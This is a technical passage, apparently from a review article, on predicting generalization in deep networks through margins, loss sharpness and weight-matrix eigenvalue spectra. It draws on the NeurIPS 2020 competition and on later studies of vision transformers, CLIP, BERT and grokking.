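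Fitting the regression requires other networks whose gaps are already known, so someone with a single network and no test data could not do it. The regression was also scored only on networks from the same pool as the ones used to fit it. It can give a positive weight to one layer and a negative weight to another, so its good fit doesn't show that larger margins go with smaller gaps at every layer. When Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues compared a network with 55 percent test accuracy to one with 85 percent, the better network had larger hidden margins but slightly smaller input margins.

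Training accuracy also varied. To get some small gaps, the researchers trained certain networks with heavy weight decay, which lowered their training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the smallest gap was 1 point and no network had more than 73 percent test accuracy, so the network with the smallest gap had at most 74 percent training accuracy. The regression's predictions may therefore partly reflect how well each network fitted its training data, which anyone can check without measuring margins.

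### The 2020 competition

The NeurIPS competition on predicting generalization (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*) dealt with both problems. Each team submitted a program that received a trained network and its training pictures and returned one number, which was supposed to be higher for networks with larger gaps. The program could inspect the weights and run the network, but it had no information about the optimizer or dropout.

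The teams could download 150 networks with known test accuracy, trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. During the development phase, a public leaderboard showed the teams' scores on 160 more networks, trained on CINIC-10, a set of similar photographs. The final ranking depended on 240 networks that the teams never saw, in four tasks with different pictures or architectures. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) reports that all the networks had at least 99 percent training accuracy, so their generalization gaps were practically equal to their test errors.

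The competition tested only same-distribution generalization, since each network's test pictures came from the same dataset as its training pictures. The final tasks showed whether a measure still worked on a new collection of networks, but not whether it could predict how a network would handle shifted inputs. The location network from the star-and-moon example could keep its two classes far apart in every layer and have large margins.

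The score was the conditional mutual information between the measure and the gap, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the tasks. A perfect predictor scores 100. The entrant zhanyu (2020) asked about a strong baseline in *About the weak and strong baselines*, and the lead organizer, Yiding Jiang, replied that adding random noise of up to 1 percentage point in either direction to the true gap gives a score of about 60 on the public networks. The winners, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, scored 22.92 on the final tasks, and the runners-up scored 10.16.

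If either network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, a score of 60 corresponds to ordering 92 percent of pairs correctly, a score of 23 corresponds to 77 percent, and a score of 10 corresponds to 69 percent. These conversions are rough because the scores are averages over tasks. They also assume that the measure tends to order networks correctly rather than backwards, although an entry could in principle order them correctly in one task and backwards in another and score well on both.

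### How the winning entry worked

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, multiplied two numbers.

The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, measures how well a layer separates the classes. For each class i, one finds the centre of its activations and the typical distance S_i of its examples from that centre. For two classes whose centres are M_ij apart, the ratio is

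(S_i + S_j) / M_ij.

If the typical distances are 1 and 2 and the centres are 6 apart, the ratio is 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 if the centres are 12 apart. The standard index takes each class's worst ratio and averages these over the classes, but Natekar and Sharma found that replacing the worst ratio with the class's average ratio over all the other classes usually worked better. Tight, well-separated clusters give a low value, which predicts a small generalization gap. Rescaling a layer's activations doesn't change the ratio, so it needs no separate normalization.

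The second number, the mixing error, is the share of blended pictures that the network misclassifies. The program makes each blend by averaging two training pictures of the same class, pixel by pixel, and checks whether the network gives it their shared label. Blending only within a class matters because these networks had mostly not been trained on mixtures, and nearly all of them might fail on a blend of a cat and a truck. The test can also expose memorized mistakes, because a network that has learned to call a mislabelled picture of a truck a cat will probably misclassify a blend of that picture with a real cat.

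The mixing error needs only the network's answers, so it is not an internal measurement. It may also have been the more useful of the two measures. On the public SVHN networks, the cluster index alone scored 7.98, the mixing error alone 22.75, and their product 32.05.

Natekar and Sharma also submitted two measures based on hidden margins. Instead of the margins of the original training pictures, one used the margins of blended pictures, and the other used the margins of pictures with changes such as flips, zooms and altered contrast. They reasoned that two networks may keep the original pictures equally far from the boundary while only one also keeps slightly different pictures far from it.

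| Final task | Networks | Test accuracy | Clusters × mixing error | Margins of blends | Margins of altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (102 classes) | 96 | 58–74% | 44.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Pets (37 classes) | 48 | 45–52% | 12.6 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Clothing (10 classes) | 64 | 90–94% | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84–93% | 25.9 | 20.8 | 15.3 |
| Average | 240 in all | | 22.9 | 13.9 | 9.3 |

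On the two leaderboard tasks in the development phase, the margins of blends averaged 38.9 and the margins of altered pictures 35.0, compared with 23.9 for the measure that later won. A team that could submit only its best development measure would have submitted the margins of blends and scored 13.9.

Mouton cites the organizers' review, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021), for drops in score of 41 percent for the winning team and 76 percent for the runners-up. The winners' figure matches a fall from 38.9 to 22.9, but those are the scores of two different measures. The winning measure's score hardly changed between the leaderboard tasks and the final ones.

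Its scores still varied widely between tasks. It scored 0.00 on the public CIFAR-10 networks but 25.9 on the final task, which used CIFAR-10 pictures and a different architecture. The choice of layer also made a large difference. For the cluster index alone, moving from the first layer to the third from last raised the score on the public CIFAR-10 networks from 1.76 to 25.22. Natekar and Sharma nevertheless used the first layer in their general version because it seemed the safest choice for networks of unknown design.

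### The other entries

The runners-up tested how well networks handled altered training images. The alterations included flips, crops, changes in colour saturation and edge filters. They penalized a network more for failing on changes that leave an image's texture intact, such as flips. Mouton reports that the organizers considered this kind of measure especially prone to overfitting, because a change that is informative for one dataset may not be for another. For example, a flipped photograph of a flower still shows a flower, but a flipped house number may no longer show a digit. Some networks had also been trained on altered images, which makes them hard to compare with the others.

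Carlos Lassance and colleagues, who came third, built a graph for each network by linking training examples with similar activations. A network scored badly if many strong links joined examples of different classes. Like the cluster index, this score measures how thoroughly a layer has separated the classes, but it is based on neighbouring examples rather than class centres.

The fifth-placed entry, *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), scored networks by how well they withstood noise. The version that did best on the final tasks did worse than the team's other measures on the public and development tasks, and it did poorly on the clothing networks. The entry's final score was apparently 6.51. In *Final leaderboard does not pick my best submission out of the 3* (2020), the organizers confirmed that score to Vashisht, who shares a surname with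 one of the entry's authors.

Later methods mostly relied less on internal measurement. Schiff and colleagues tracked how accuracy changes as the blending gets stronger, and reached an average score of 24.18 on the final tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained image generators to produce an artificial test set and measured each network's accuracy on it. Their average score was 50.93 on the public and development tasks, but they reported no scores for the flower and pet tasks, which had too few pictures to train good generators. Mouton, who reviews both methods, doubts that the second counts as a complexity measure, since it doesn't link generalization to any property of the network.

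Mouton also cautions that these later researchers could see all the tasks and did not set the final ones aside while developing their methods. Even the runners-up used their three permitted final submissions to try different settings. Natekar and Sharma used theirs to test three different measures, and Mouton considers only those three scores truly reliable.

### Where hidden margins succeed and fail

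Mouton then tested ordinary hidden margins, without blends or alterations, on all eight of the competition's tasks. The first test fitted the 2018 regression to two thirds of the networks in each task and used it to predict the test accuracy of the rest. The second ranked the networks by their average normalized margin at a chosen layer. In the table, a positive τ means that networks with larger margins tend to have higher test accuracy.

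| Task | Test accuracy | Regression R² | τ, first hidden layer | τ, last hidden layer | τ, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67–86% | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| SVHN | 70–95% | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CINIC-10, batch norm | 54–68% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| CINIC-10, no batch norm | 25–67% | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Flowers | 58–74% | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Pets | 45–52% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
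| Clothing | 90–94% | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 84–93% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

(Batch norm, or batch normalization, rescales a layer's activations during training.)

The regression did well on the first three tasks, which supports the 2018 result on networks that had all fitted their training data. But it was unreliable when fitted to few networks. The R² values in the table use only two numbers per layer. With the original five, R² fell to −0.85 on the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalization. On the augmented CIFAR-10 task, using all five and also adding the input layer lowered the average R² to below −2,000, because the regression was then fitting 20 weights to 21 networks.

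Without a regression, the result depended heavily on the layer. In the CINIC-10 task with batch normalization, the first layer's margins ranked 90 percent of pairs correctly, and the last layer's only 55 percent. In the first CIFAR-10 task, the last layer was better. The first layer had the highest average τ, at 0.51, but Mouton could identify it as the best layer only because the test accuracies were known. On the competition's score, the first layer's margins averaged 8.3 over the four final tasks, below the runners-up and about a third of the winning score.

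Mouton attributes the poor results on pets and clothing to the narrow ranges of test accuracy, 7 and 3 percentage points. Small differences are harder to predict, but developers often face them when choosing between the last few candidates, which all work reasonably well.

Input margins did worse than hidden ones on average, although they had predicted generalization in an earlier experiment by Mouton in which the networks differed only in width. One possible reason is that any change to the pixels counts toward an input margin, including faint noise that no real photograph would contain. In *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), Mouton and colleagues therefore measure the margin only along the directions in which the training pictures vary most. They report that these constrained margins generally predict generalization better than all the other margin measures and beat other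 recent measures on the competition's networks.

Changing the normalization made less difference. Chuang and colleagues replaced the overall spread of the activations with a measure that accounts for class clusters. In Mouton's comparison, their hidden-margin measure averaged 27.29 on the public and development tasks but 7.55 on the final ones.

### Whether larger margins cause better generalization

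*When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), which extends margin bounds to quantum neural networks, calls margin-based measures some of the strongest predictors of generalization in deep learning. This claim fits the 2018 regressions and the competition's development phase better than the final tasks, where both of the winning team's margin measures scored below 14.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) defines a "generalization interval", which is essentially a margin measured in one chosen direction. Under a linear approximation, the interval is at least as long as the output margin, less a constant, divided by the rate at which the outputs change in that direction. This bound has the same form as the distance formula above. It explains why larger output margins should leave more room around a training example, but it doesn't establish how many new examples fall within that room.

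If larger margins caused better generalization, training a network to have larger margins should reduce its test error. According to Mouton, Elsayed and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for training examples that lay too close to the boundary. The penalty increased the average margin and made the networks more robust to adversarial changes and to wrong labels in the training data. With clean labels, however, test accuracy did not improve significantly over ordinary training.

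*Flavors of Margin* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for small networks with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data with different optimization rules. It compares final margins with test accuracy over 20 runs and finds that larger margins alone are unlikely to explain large improvements in generalization in this setting. What happened early in training also seemed important, and the final margin may not reflect it.

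## Sharpness of the loss around the trained weights

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights move, whereas margins measure how far an input can move before the network's answer changes. A version of sharpness had the best granulated score in the 2019 study, but that result was on small convolutional networks. It did worse when later researchers tested it on much larger networks and on shifted data.

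### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

Let L(w) be the training loss at the trained weights w, and let Δ be a small change to the weights. There are two common definitions:

average-case sharpness = the average of L(w + Δ) − L(w) over random Δ

worst-case sharpness = the largest value of L(w + Δ) − L(w) for any Δ of length at most ρ.

In the average case, each weight gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ. If ρ is small and w is at a minimum of the loss, average-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), and worst-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times its largest eigenvalue.

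Average-case and worst-case sharpness can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has Hessian eigenvalues of 10, 0, 0 and 0, and network B has 4, 4, 4 and 4. With ρ = 0.1, A has lower average-case sharpness than B (0.05 versus 0.08) but higher worst-case sharpness (0.05 versus 0.02). If training stops before reaching a minimum, as it often does with large networks, worst-case sharpness at a small radius mostly reflects the slope of the loss rather than its curvature.

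*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) estimates average-case sharpness by adding noise to the weights 100 times and averaging the rise in loss. It estimates worst-case sharpness by taking 20 gradient steps that increase the loss while keeping the weights within the permitted region. On the larger networks, it does this with 2,048 training examples in eight batches.

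Software can estimate the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H by multiplying H by a list of numbers v, without writing out H itself. Hutchinson's method fills v with random signs and averages v·Hv over many draws. If H has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v = (1, 1) gives 7 and v = (1, −1) gives 3, and their average, 5, is the trace. The Lanczos method multiplies by H repeatedly to build a much smaller table whose eigenvalues approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H.

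### The PAC-Bayes argument

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the idea that flat minima generalize better from the idea that training tends to end in large low-loss regions, which are flat. People often combine these ideas, which together would explain why training usually finds networks that generalize.

The main theoretical support for the first idea comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a network with random noise in its weights. The **prior** P is a probability distribution over weights that one fixes before seeing the training data. The **posterior** Q is a distribution that may depend on the data. With 99 percent probability over the choice of m training examples,

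error of Q on new data ≤ training error of Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + log(100m)) / (2(m − 1)) ],

where both errors are averages over Q. The **KL divergence**, KL(Q‖P), measures how much Q differs from P and is zero if they are the same.

P is commonly a Gaussian with standard deviation σ centered on the starting weights w₀, and Q is the same Gaussian centered on the trained weights w. The divergence is then ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), which shrinks as σ grows. A flat network can take more noise before its training error rises.

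For example, suppose two networks each end up at a distance of 10 from their starting weights after training on 50,000 examples. The flat one still has almost no training error at σ = 0.1, so its divergence is 5,000 and its error ceiling is about 22 percent. The sharp one tolerates only σ = 0.05, which makes the divergence 20,000 and the ceiling about 45 percent. (One has to choose σ in advance, or pay a small penalty for picking it from a preset list.)

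This bound gives a real but limited reason to expect flatness to help. It applies to the noisy network rather than the trained one, and it depends on the distance ‖w − w₀‖ as well as on flatness. As with the norm bounds, a smaller bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The bound also covers only new data from the training distribution, not shifted data.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

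A more basic problem is that two networks can give identical answers but have very different sharpness. For example, a ReLU network with one weight in each layer, u and then v, outputs v × max(0, ux). If its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, the squared-error loss is (uv − 1)² when u is positive.

The weights u = 1 and v = 1 fit the example exactly. Multiplying the first layer by c = 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives u = 10 and v = 0.1, and the output stays the same for every input. But the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is 2(u² + v²), which rises from 4 to about 200. Adding 0.1 to v now raises the loss by 1 instead of 0.01. A larger c would make the network arbitrarily sharp. Dinh and colleagues pointed this out for ReLU networks in 2017.

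Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, fixes this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In both versions of the network, a 10 percent increase in v raises the output from 1 to 1.1 and the loss by 0.01. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness also stays the same under the main rescalings in modern image networks, including those that batch normalization allows.

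Adaptive sharpness does not correct for the scale of the logits, which is also a problem for output margins. If a network already classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying its last layer by ten moves both its cross-entropy and its adaptive sharpness towards zero. One remedy is logit normalization, which divides each example's logits by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

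Another symmetry is that adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this makes a popular shortcut for computing relative flatness unreliable. Relative flatness combines the curvature in the last layer with the size of its weights. The shortcut includes the squared size of all the last layer's weights, so adding the same list of numbers to each class's weights can make the result arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. Subtracting the average of the classes' weights from each class's weights first solves the problem.

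Opazo also examines a published robustness certificate based on the shortcut, meant to limit how much the loss can rise when an input changes slightly. The certificate omits the slope of the loss on individual examples on the grounds that it is zero at a minimum, but only the average slope over the training set has to be zero there. In a small counterexample, the loss rises by more than 210 times the certified amount. For five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with a permitted rise of 0.1, the limit based on curvature alone allowed the loss to rise by more than this for 24 percent of the network–image pairs.

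*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) takes a more general approach and defines flatness after removing symmetries that leave the function unchanged. It derives generalization bounds from this definition, under assumptions about how well the training examples cover the data distribution.

### Tests on larger networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts error once the rescaling problem is gone. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which should have made the task easier than in the earlier studies. The pools were:

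- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes
- 54 vision transformers trained first on a larger version of ImageNet
- 72 versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet
- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another
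- 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, excluding any with more than 1 percent training error.

The table gives τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error. A positive value means sharper networks tend to have higher error, as the theory suggests. Each cell gives the result with logit normalization, then without it.

| Pool | Same-source test data | Shifted test data |
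|---|---|---|
| ImageNet transformers | 0.08 / −0.42 | 0.09 / −0.27 (ImageNet-R) |
| Transformers with larger pre-training | −0.48 / −0.10 | −0.46 / −0.01 (ImageNet-R) |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 0.04 / 0.20 | −0.39 / −0.51 (ImageNet-R) |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.04 / 0.04 | −0.09 / −0.24 (HANS) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNets | 0.30 / −0.36 | 0.18 / −0.42 (corrupted pictures) |
| CIFAR-10 transformers | −0.20 / −0.68 | −0.23 / −0.63 (corrupted pictures) |

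(ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. HANS contains sentence pairs for which a shortcut based on shared words gives the wrong answer.)

Few of these values are positive, and none is large. The CLIP networks show the opposite pattern most clearly. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, τ was −0.58 without normalization, so the sharper network had the lower error in about 79 percent of pairs.

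The learning rate probably explains why flatter networks have lower error when ResNets are trained from scratch, but higher error on unfamiliar pictures when CLIP is fine-tuned. Networks trained with higher learning rates tended to be flatter. For ResNets trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalization. When fine-tuning CLIP, a high learning rate changes more of the features that CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset and that help it with unfamiliar pictures.

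Among the CIFAR-10 ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with error within groups trained with the same data augmentation and the same use of mixup (training on blends of pictures), but not when the groups were combined. This fits Dziugaite and colleagues' finding that a measure can work in some environments and fail in others.

The BERT networks are a natural test of underspecification, since they differ only in their random seeds. They do about equally well on MNLI, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranges from 5 to 55 percent. Worst-case sharpness barely distinguished the better networks from the worse ones. One version of average-case sharpness had a τ of −0.58 with error on that part of HANS, a fairly strong relationship, but contrary to expectation, the sharper networks tended to have lower error. With twice as much noise, τ was only −0.16, and on another part of HANS the original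 version had a τ of 0.16. Without labelled HANS examples, nobody would have known which version to use or whether high sharpness meant higher or lower error.

The one positive exception was among the 56 ImageNet transformers, where average-case sharpness with logit normalization had a τ between 0.42 and 0.46 on ImageNet and between 0.29 and 0.43 on four shifted datasets. A τ of 0.46 means that 73 percent of pairs are in the right order. In the pool with the same architecture but larger pre-training, the same measure's τ on ImageNet was between −0.11 and −0.25.

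Andriushchenko and colleagues use a simple model to argue that no single definition of sharpness could work for all data. The model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, where each weight is a product uᵢvᵢ. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of these products, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A small sum suggests good generalization if only a few inputs matter, but a small maximum is a better sign if many inputs matter about equally. They trained 200 such models on data they had designed so that 90 percent of the inputs were irrelevant. They therefore knew to use average-case sharpness, which had a τ of about 0.8 with the test loss.

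### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the trace and the largest eigenvalue each miss part of the Hessian's spectrum, and that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread. They take the eigenvalues λᵢ of one layer's Hessian and divide each by the trace to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is then

(1/(α − 1)) × log(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α),

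where α is a positive number other than 1. Here α is a setting of the measure, not the spectral exponent of a weight matrix.

With α = 2, the Rényi sharpness of four equal eigenvalues is log 0.25, or −1.39. Eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.06, which counts as much sharper. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 does not change the score, so rescaling a layer has no effect. Rényi sharpness also does not measure how much the loss rises, because a layer with steep curvature in every direction scores the same as one that is almost flat in every direction.

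Zhang and colleagues tested it on ResNets and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), with different learning rates, batch sizes, optimizers and amounts of weight decay. They also tested it on the 56 ImageNet transformers and 72 CLIP networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used. They report that it correlated strongly and consistently with the generalization gap in all of these experiments, and more strongly than the older measures did. The experiments included a set of ResNets trained with and without mixup and heavy augmentation, on which adaptive sharpness had failed.

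This is the best recent evidence that some measure of curvature can rank networks, but the scores are probably somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues tried about 30 values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which requires already knowing the gaps. They gave the older measures a similar advantage by choosing the best of 13 radii. Their rule for choosing between α below 1 and α above 1 from the shape of the spectrum agreed with the best value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, and they recommend 0.5 and 1.5 as defaults. A fairer test would fix the layer and α before testing them on new networks.

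Zhang and colleagues also used a narrower target than the 2023 study did: the difference between test loss and training loss on data from the same source. They used no shifted test data, so their results don't conflict with the negative correlations on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A. Their experiments also don't show whether Rényi sharpness would have shown negative correlations on those datasets.

### A bound for small transformers

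In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) defend flatness on theoretical grounds. They study functions that take a string of bits and return a weighted sum of parity terms. Each term depends on whether a chosen set of the bits contains an even number of ones. The degree D is the number of bits in each term, and the sparsity ω is the number of terms.

They first design by hand a transformer that computes such a function exactly, and prove that the trace of its Hessian grows no faster than ωD³. They then assume that training finds a network that fits the training data perfectly, with weights no larger and a loss no sharper than the hand-built network's. Under this assumption, a PAC-Bayes bound calculated from the hand-built network's size and sharpness also covers the trained network, so they don't need to measure the trained network.

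They checked this on transformers with two layers and one attention head, trained on 8,192 examples of random functions with degrees from 1 to 5. The generalization gap grew faster and faster with degree, especially for functions with many terms, as the bound predicts. The trained networks had weight norms and sharpness about a hundred times lower than the hand-built ones, which supports the assumption in the second step. The bound is informative at 8,192 examples for some simple functions, but only with a measured value for one term. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples to be informative for a function with ten terms of degree 2.

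Low sharpness can help explain why transformers generalize better on some functions than on others. But the bound is the same for every network that learns a given function and meets the assumption, so it cannot rank them. Lintilhac and Shaikh did not test whether measured sharpness could rank them, and their main experiments did not include shifted data.

### Training for flatness and measuring it

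Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method meant to find flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way uphill, to roughly where the nearby loss is highest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) often improves test accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a 56-layer ResNet from 72.6 to 74.9 percent and that of a wider ResNet from 81.5 to 83.6 percent. Their own variant, which penalizes a rough gradient-based proxy for Rényi sharpness, reached 75.7 and 83.7 percent.

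In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested whether the improved networks are flatter and whether flatness predicts accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of training examples each time. Higher values of both measures in the table mean a sharper network, despite the second one's name.

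| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

SAM improved accuracy on both kinds of test image, but it made the networks sharper on both measures. It also roughly quadrupled a third measure, which is based on small random changes to the weights. The baseline is the flattest of the five, but it is 19 points less accurate than the best.

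Part of this may come from the networks' confidence rather than the shape of the function. Without logit normalization, such measures shrink as a network becomes more certain about its training examples. The baseline fitted its training pictures perfectly, while the augmented networks got 1 to 2 percent of theirs wrong. But in another experiment, which avoids differences in accuracy, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Sharpness rose as the gap shrank, even though every network classified all the training and test points correctly. Sharpness also rose when they gave some points random labels, which did harm test accuracy. High sharpness could therefore mean that a network has memorized noise, or only that the classes are close together.

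Sharper networks aren't reliably more accurate either. On TinyImageNet, SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 percent and slightly lowered both of the sharpness measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues could compute. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made the networks sharper and about one percentage point less accurate.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes networks robust to weight changes in some important directions without making the loss flat overall. A developer can test SAM without knowing why it works, by training with and without it and comparing accuracy on held-out data. SAM's success in that test doesn't justify using sharpness to choose between two trained networks.

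To test whether flatness affects generalization, Han and colleagues trained networks to be less flat, as measured by relative flatness, and found that this delayed the rise in test accuracy during grokking. Opazo's analysis complicates this result because Han and colleagues' penalty used the flawed shortcut. In 45 paired tests, Opazo took two versions of a network with identical predictions and applied one training step with the penalty to each. Their predictions then differed, which would not happen if the penalty acted only on the function the network computes. With the corrected penalty, their predictions still matched. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, penalties of this kind substantially suppressed generalization, which recovered when Opazo removed them. The evidence that they specifically delay generalization after a network has memorized its training data was less consistent.

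## Eigenvalue spectra of the weight matrices

Measures based on the eigenvalues of the weight matrices require no training examples, unlike sharpness and margins. Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, developed the best-known of these measures. Martin also wrote WeightWatcher, the free software that most studies use to compute them.

### From a weight matrix to alpha

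The calculation starts with one layer's weight matrix W, which has N rows and M columns (with N at least as large as M). One forms the correlation matrix

X = WᵀW / N

and finds its M eigenvalues. Each is the square of a factor by which W stretches its inputs in some direction, divided by N. If W triples one coordinate and leaves a second unchanged, the eigenvalues are 9/2 = 4.5 and 1/2 = 0.5.

If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with variance σ², almost all the eigenvalues lie between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))². This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a square matrix with σ = 1, the range is 0 to 4. Training usually pushes some eigenvalues far above the upper limit, forming a tail in which the density of eigenvalues near λ falls roughly as λ^(−α), where α is the spectral exponent, or alpha. Eigenvalues near 20 are a quarter as common as eigenvalues near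 10 if α = 2, and a sixteenth as common if α = 4, so a smaller alpha means a heavier tail.

If n eigenvalues lie in the tail, which starts at λ_min, the standard estimate is

α = 1 + n / [ln(λ₁/λ_min) + … + ln(λₙ/λ_min)].

Eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with λ_min = 1 give an alpha of 1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96. To choose λ_min, the software tries many values and keeps the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data. A value that is too high leaves a short tail and makes alpha too large. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) calls this kind of fitting "very finicky" and recommends looking at the plots as well.

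A network's alpha is the average over its layers. Martin and Mahoney leave out layers with an alpha of 8 or more, because the power law probably doesn't describe them. AlphaHat instead weights each layer's alpha by the scale of its eigenvalues:

AlphaHat = (α₁ log₁₀ λ₁ᵐᵃˣ + … + α_L log₁₀ λ_Lᵐᵃˣ) / L,

where L is the number of layers and λᵐᵃˣ is a layer's largest eigenvalue. A layer with α = 3 contributes 6 to the sum if its largest eigenvalue is 100, and 3 if it is 10.

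Unlike alpha, AlphaHat depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has alphas of 4 and 2. Multiplying the first layer by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it adds 2 to the first layer's logarithm and subtracts 2 from the second's. AlphaHat therefore rises by (4 × 2 − 2 × 2)/2 = 2.

### What the theory predicts, and what supports it

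Martin and Mahoney call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularization. The idea is that training builds up correlations among a layer's weights at many scales, even without an explicit penalty such as weight decay, and that these correlations produce the heavy tail. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, give this guide to alpha:

| Alpha of a layer | Interpretation |
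|---|---|
| Above about 5 or 6 | Nearly random, with little learned structure |
| Between 2 and about 5 or 6 | Well-formed correlations, and usually better generalization |
| 2 | The ideal value |
| Below 2 | Overfitted to the training data |

Most of these claims come from observation. The Marchenko–Pastur law is a theorem about random matrices, not trained ones. Martin and Mahoney found that most layers of well-trained public models have alphas between 2 and 6. The argument that 2 is the ideal value comes from a later "semi-empirical" theory by Martin and Hinrichs, which borrows methods from statistical mechanics. Prakash and Martin call 2 a "theoretically established universal cutoff", but they concede that some very well-trained models have layers with much higher alphas and that nobody fully understands why.

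Mahoney is among the authors of a 2026 attempt to fill this gap. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, write that spectral measures "lack a rigorous statistical justification". They treat the last layer as a regression on the features that the earlier layers produce, and ask how probable the training labels are given those features, averaged over possible last-layer weights. If the network fits the labels exactly, using the smallest last-layer weights that can do so, the answer depends only on the eigenvalues of the last layer, apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data. With the best choice of one constant, the resulting score is

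½ × ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues),

plus a fixed number, and lower is better. Eigenvalues of 4 and 4 give 0, while 7 and 1 give 0.21. By this formula alone, the best last layer would have equal eigenvalues and no tail. Wilson and colleagues then assume a specific family of heavy-tailed spectra and hold the constant fixed. Under further assumptions, they prove that there is an optimal heaviness. The optimum depends on the constant and on the shape of the matrix, so the proof does not single out α = 2.

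They also compared the score with accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like τ. It was −0.71 for a collection of ImageNet models, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. These correlations support the score, but a random ordering of six models would produce one at least as negative about 9 percent of the time for the Pythia value and 5 percent for the Qwen3.5 value. The models within each of these two families also differ in size, which could itself predict accuracy. The score did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for models with dropout before the last layer, and the older spectral measures did no better on the vision transformers.

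As two ResNets trained, the score followed the test loss closely, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. But Wilson and colleagues had set the constant using the epoch with the lowest test error, which requires test data. When they recomputed the constant at each epoch from the weights alone, the correlation was poor.

### Public models and a Simpson's paradox

The early evidence for AlphaHat came from hundreds of public vision and language models, where Martin, Peng and Mahoney found that it predicted trends in quality better than norms did. Wilson and colleagues point out that this result applies to comparisons within a group of related models. Nearly all public models perform well, and those within a series often differ in depth, so it was unclear whether AlphaHat's success came from the shape of the spectrum or its scale.

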